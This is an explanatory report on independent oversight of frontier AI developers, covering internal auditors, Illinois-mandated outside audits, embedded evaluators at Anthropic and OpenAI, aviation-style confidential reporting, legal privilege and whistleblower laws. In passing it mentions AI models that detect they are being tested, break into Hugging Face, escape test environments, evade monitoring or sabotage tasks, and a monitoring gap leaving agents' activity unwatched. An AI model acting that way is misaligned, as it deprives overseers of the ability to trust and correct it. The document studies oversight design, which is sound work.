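| Who pays? | The developer | The developer, under the Illinois law | Varies; METR raises its own funding |
| What can they see? | In principle, everything | Whatever the audit reasonably requires | Internal systems, staff and documents, within agreed limits |
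| Can they stop a release? | No, but they report to a board that can | No | No |
| Who has adopted it? | Few developers mention it in their frameworks | Illinois, from 2028 | Anthropic and OpenAI, since autumn 2026 |

### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, so the executives they audit don't control what the directors hear. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed this arrangement for AI labs in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). In the standard model he uses, research and product teams manage the risks they create, risk and compliance staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both.

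Schuett expects internal auditors to find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. An auditor who can read engineers' original entries in the risk register gives the board a source of information besides the short list that managers have edited.

He also acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether auditors can recognise bad practices. AI makes the last problem worse, because an auditor trained at a bank to spot missing signatures may not notice that a model could have detected it was being tested. Most of the frameworks that SaferAI scored in 2025 gave internal auditors no role.

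### Outside auditors and who pays them

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. It defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but at the highest they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

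Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level 1 and recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet. So as of January 2026, no developer could commission an audit that would reliably expose its own determined attempt to deceive the auditor.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar rule. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, requires a yearly audit from January 2028. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A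 U.S. House bill from July 2026 also proposes audits of frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can hire someone else the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

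An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' independence can matter. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a trial of a different system. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

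The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a second person can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures misalignment. Still, paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random would be feasible for a handful of developers. Brundage and colleagues want rules that stop companies from picking auditors they expect to be lenient, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors.

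### Evaluators with desks in the lab

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, including one that could leave agents' activity largely unmonitored. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems would have been very unlikely to find it. Anthropic fixed another of the problems in less than a day.

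*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses this pilot to argue for giving evaluators about the same access as a developer's own risk assessors. Most earlier outside tests had examined a model through a remote connection. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal little about whether the company's monitoring would catch the model doing it.

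The second attempt went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the models that broke into Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess. METR had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August, so it is better able than most auditors to risk displeasing a developer.

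Anthropic still has a lot of control over what the public sees. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, though METR has less reason than Anthropic to make the findings sound reassuring.

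OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

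If an engineer tells Apollo that a safeguard has been off for months, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined, but it can't publish the engineer's account without other evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI picked good partners, but he argues that the terms fall well short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

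None of these evaluators can block a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending findings to a named senior safety employee, and serious or unresolved ones to the board or a similar body. They also want a way to take findings to the government if that fails. METR's public account of its March pilot describes no formal procedure for handling a problem that Anthropic refused to fix. US meat inspectors have much more power, because a slaughterhouse can't produce meat for people to eat unless a federal inspector is present.

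### Confidential reports from pilots

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to approach the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

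The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a national reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, therefore took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report.

A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds out about it, although the FAA can still record the violation. The violation must have been unintentional, the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years, and the case can't involve an accident, a crime or a lack of competence.

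The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and several thousand a month by the 2010s. This growth suggests crews trust the programme, but it doesn't show how much safer the programme has made flying. Crashes became much rarer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. NASA warns against using the reports to estimate how often a problem happens, because people choose what to report.

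Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and, usually, the pilots' union. These generally protect crews from punishment unless a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. It is less certain that courts will protect the reports from disclosure. A federal court in Florida gave them limited protection in 1997, in lawsuits over a crash in Colombia. In 2008, a court in Kentucky refused to protect them in a case about a crash that killed 49 people.

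An AI equivalent of aviation's confidential incident reporting could collect accounts of models that escaped a test environment, evaded monitoring or sabotaged a task, and send them to every developer without naming the source. These reports would be harder to anonymise than pilots' reports because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, while only a few companies train frontier models. A description of the test might be enough to identify the lab.

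### Keeping safety analysis out of court

American hospitals have stronger legal protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to an approved patient safety organisation, which compares cases from many hospitals. Courts generally can't order the hospital to hand over that analysis in a malpractice case. The Act makes an exception for criminal cases if a judge privately reviews the analysis and finds that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

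The evidence that this made patients safer is weak. The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and that nearly all of those found it valuable, but this is the hospitals' own opinion and doesn't measure deaths or injuries. In 2012, the same office found that hospital staff had not reported 86% of the harmful events it identified among Medicare patients. In most of these cases, staff hadn't thought of the event as something to report, and a promise of confidentiality doesn't change what they recognise as reportable.

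Confidentiality can also protect a hospital that has done wrong. An injured patient may need the internal analysis to learn what happened, and a hospital could try to move embarrassing documents into the protected system. In Florida, a hospital argued that federal law let it withhold incident reports from the family of a badly injured patient. The state's supreme court ruled for the family in 2017 because Florida law required the hospital to keep those reports anyway.

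The usual answer is to protect the analysis but not the underlying facts. The 2005 law leaves medical charts, bills and other original records available to the patient's lawyers. For AI, logs of what a model did would stay available, while the engineers' discussion of why the safeguard failed would be confidential. This requires a rule that developers keep the logs, because a company without them could hide the facts by putting its only account of an escape in a protected report.

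Even with good logs, victims would lose evidence. Logs record what the model did, but internal analysis often shows who knew about the danger and when, which a plaintiff needs to prove negligence. Courts already disagree over how much of the legal advice on Meta's research should stay secret, and a new privilege would give companies another way to withhold such material. Limiting protection to near misses, roughly as the FAA does, seems a better compromise. Nobody has been hurt in a near miss, so nobody loses evidence about their own injury, although a later victim of the same fault still might.

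Existing AI laws don't offer this protection. Illinois exempts incident reports from public records requests, but its law doesn't stop a plaintiff from seeking them in court. Outside reviews can also become evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order requiring Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They warn that as long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a developer that invites evaluators in takes on legal risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

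### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who have given up on internal channels need protection from their own company. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the law would have given him little help, because most whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal conduct and the dangers he feared weren't illegal.

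California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars developers from punishing certain employees who tell the authorities, or a suitable person inside the company, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the danger has to meet the law's definition of catastrophic. An OpenAI employee who had predicted the Hugging Face break-in might not have been protected, because that incident fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

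The protection also covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a contractor who rates a model's answers or an engineer in another department who sees something alarming.

Illinois uses almost the same definitions. Its law requires large developers to give people who report anonymously a monthly update on the investigation, and to share these reports every quarter with directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This gets a warning to the board without a manager deciding whether it belongs in the top ten risks. But the law sets no fine for retaliation and gives employees no new right to sue. A dismissed engineer would probably have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act.

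Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and added contractors. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced a wider House bill in October. It would cover people at any company under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, which is already demanding safety records from AI developers. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

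Even under a good law, employees still have to prove that they were punished for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says it dismissed her for unrelated misconduct, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor colleagues who are thinking of speaking up can tell who is right.

### Two failures as test cases

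The engineers at Macondo listed a possible blowout under cost in their risk register. An internal auditor could have found this in minutes by sorting the register by category, and would also have seen the more serious problem, that nobody had updated it for months. But an auditor who checked only for the description and plan that BP's standard required for each risk could have passed the register.

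Whistleblower protection would have done little to correct the label, since there is no sign that anyone thought it was wrong. A confidential reporting programme might have helped with a different problem, the inflow of oil or gas in March. If the crew had reported it to a neutral body, as pilots do, an outsider might have asked why it took so long to notice, though the body would have had only six weeks to act.

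Biology filters were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A contractor who received an answer that should have been blocked might have noticed, but the California law doesn't protect contractors.

An audit like the one Illinois will require could easily have missed the gap too. The auditor has to check whether a developer complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it follows its own. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so they can research, develop or evaluate it, which is roughly what these contractors were doing. But the rules cover a developer's internal use of its models, so a careful auditor might have examined the platforms as internal use. An auditor who checked only released products would have found working filters and a policy that described them correctly.

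On-site access did not reveal the problem either. A METR employee was at Anthropic in March 2026, while the biology filters on the contractors' platforms were still off, but was there to test the monitoring of AI agents. Nobody had asked METR to check the filters.

Testing every route by which people can reach the model, using a harmless request designed to trigger the filter, is simple and would have exposed the gap. If one of 20 routes were unprotected, an auditor who tested five at random would have a one-in-four chance of finding it, so it makes sense to test all 20. The developer shouldn't be the only one to draw up the list of routes, because Anthropic had overlooked the contractors' platforms. An auditor could compare the list with billing records or network logs, which would show traffic from any platform the safety team had forgotten.

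Auditors also have to repeat the test, because an engineer can switch a filter off after the audit. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, if a company opened a new platform for contractors, the old result would not hold until someone had tested the filters there.
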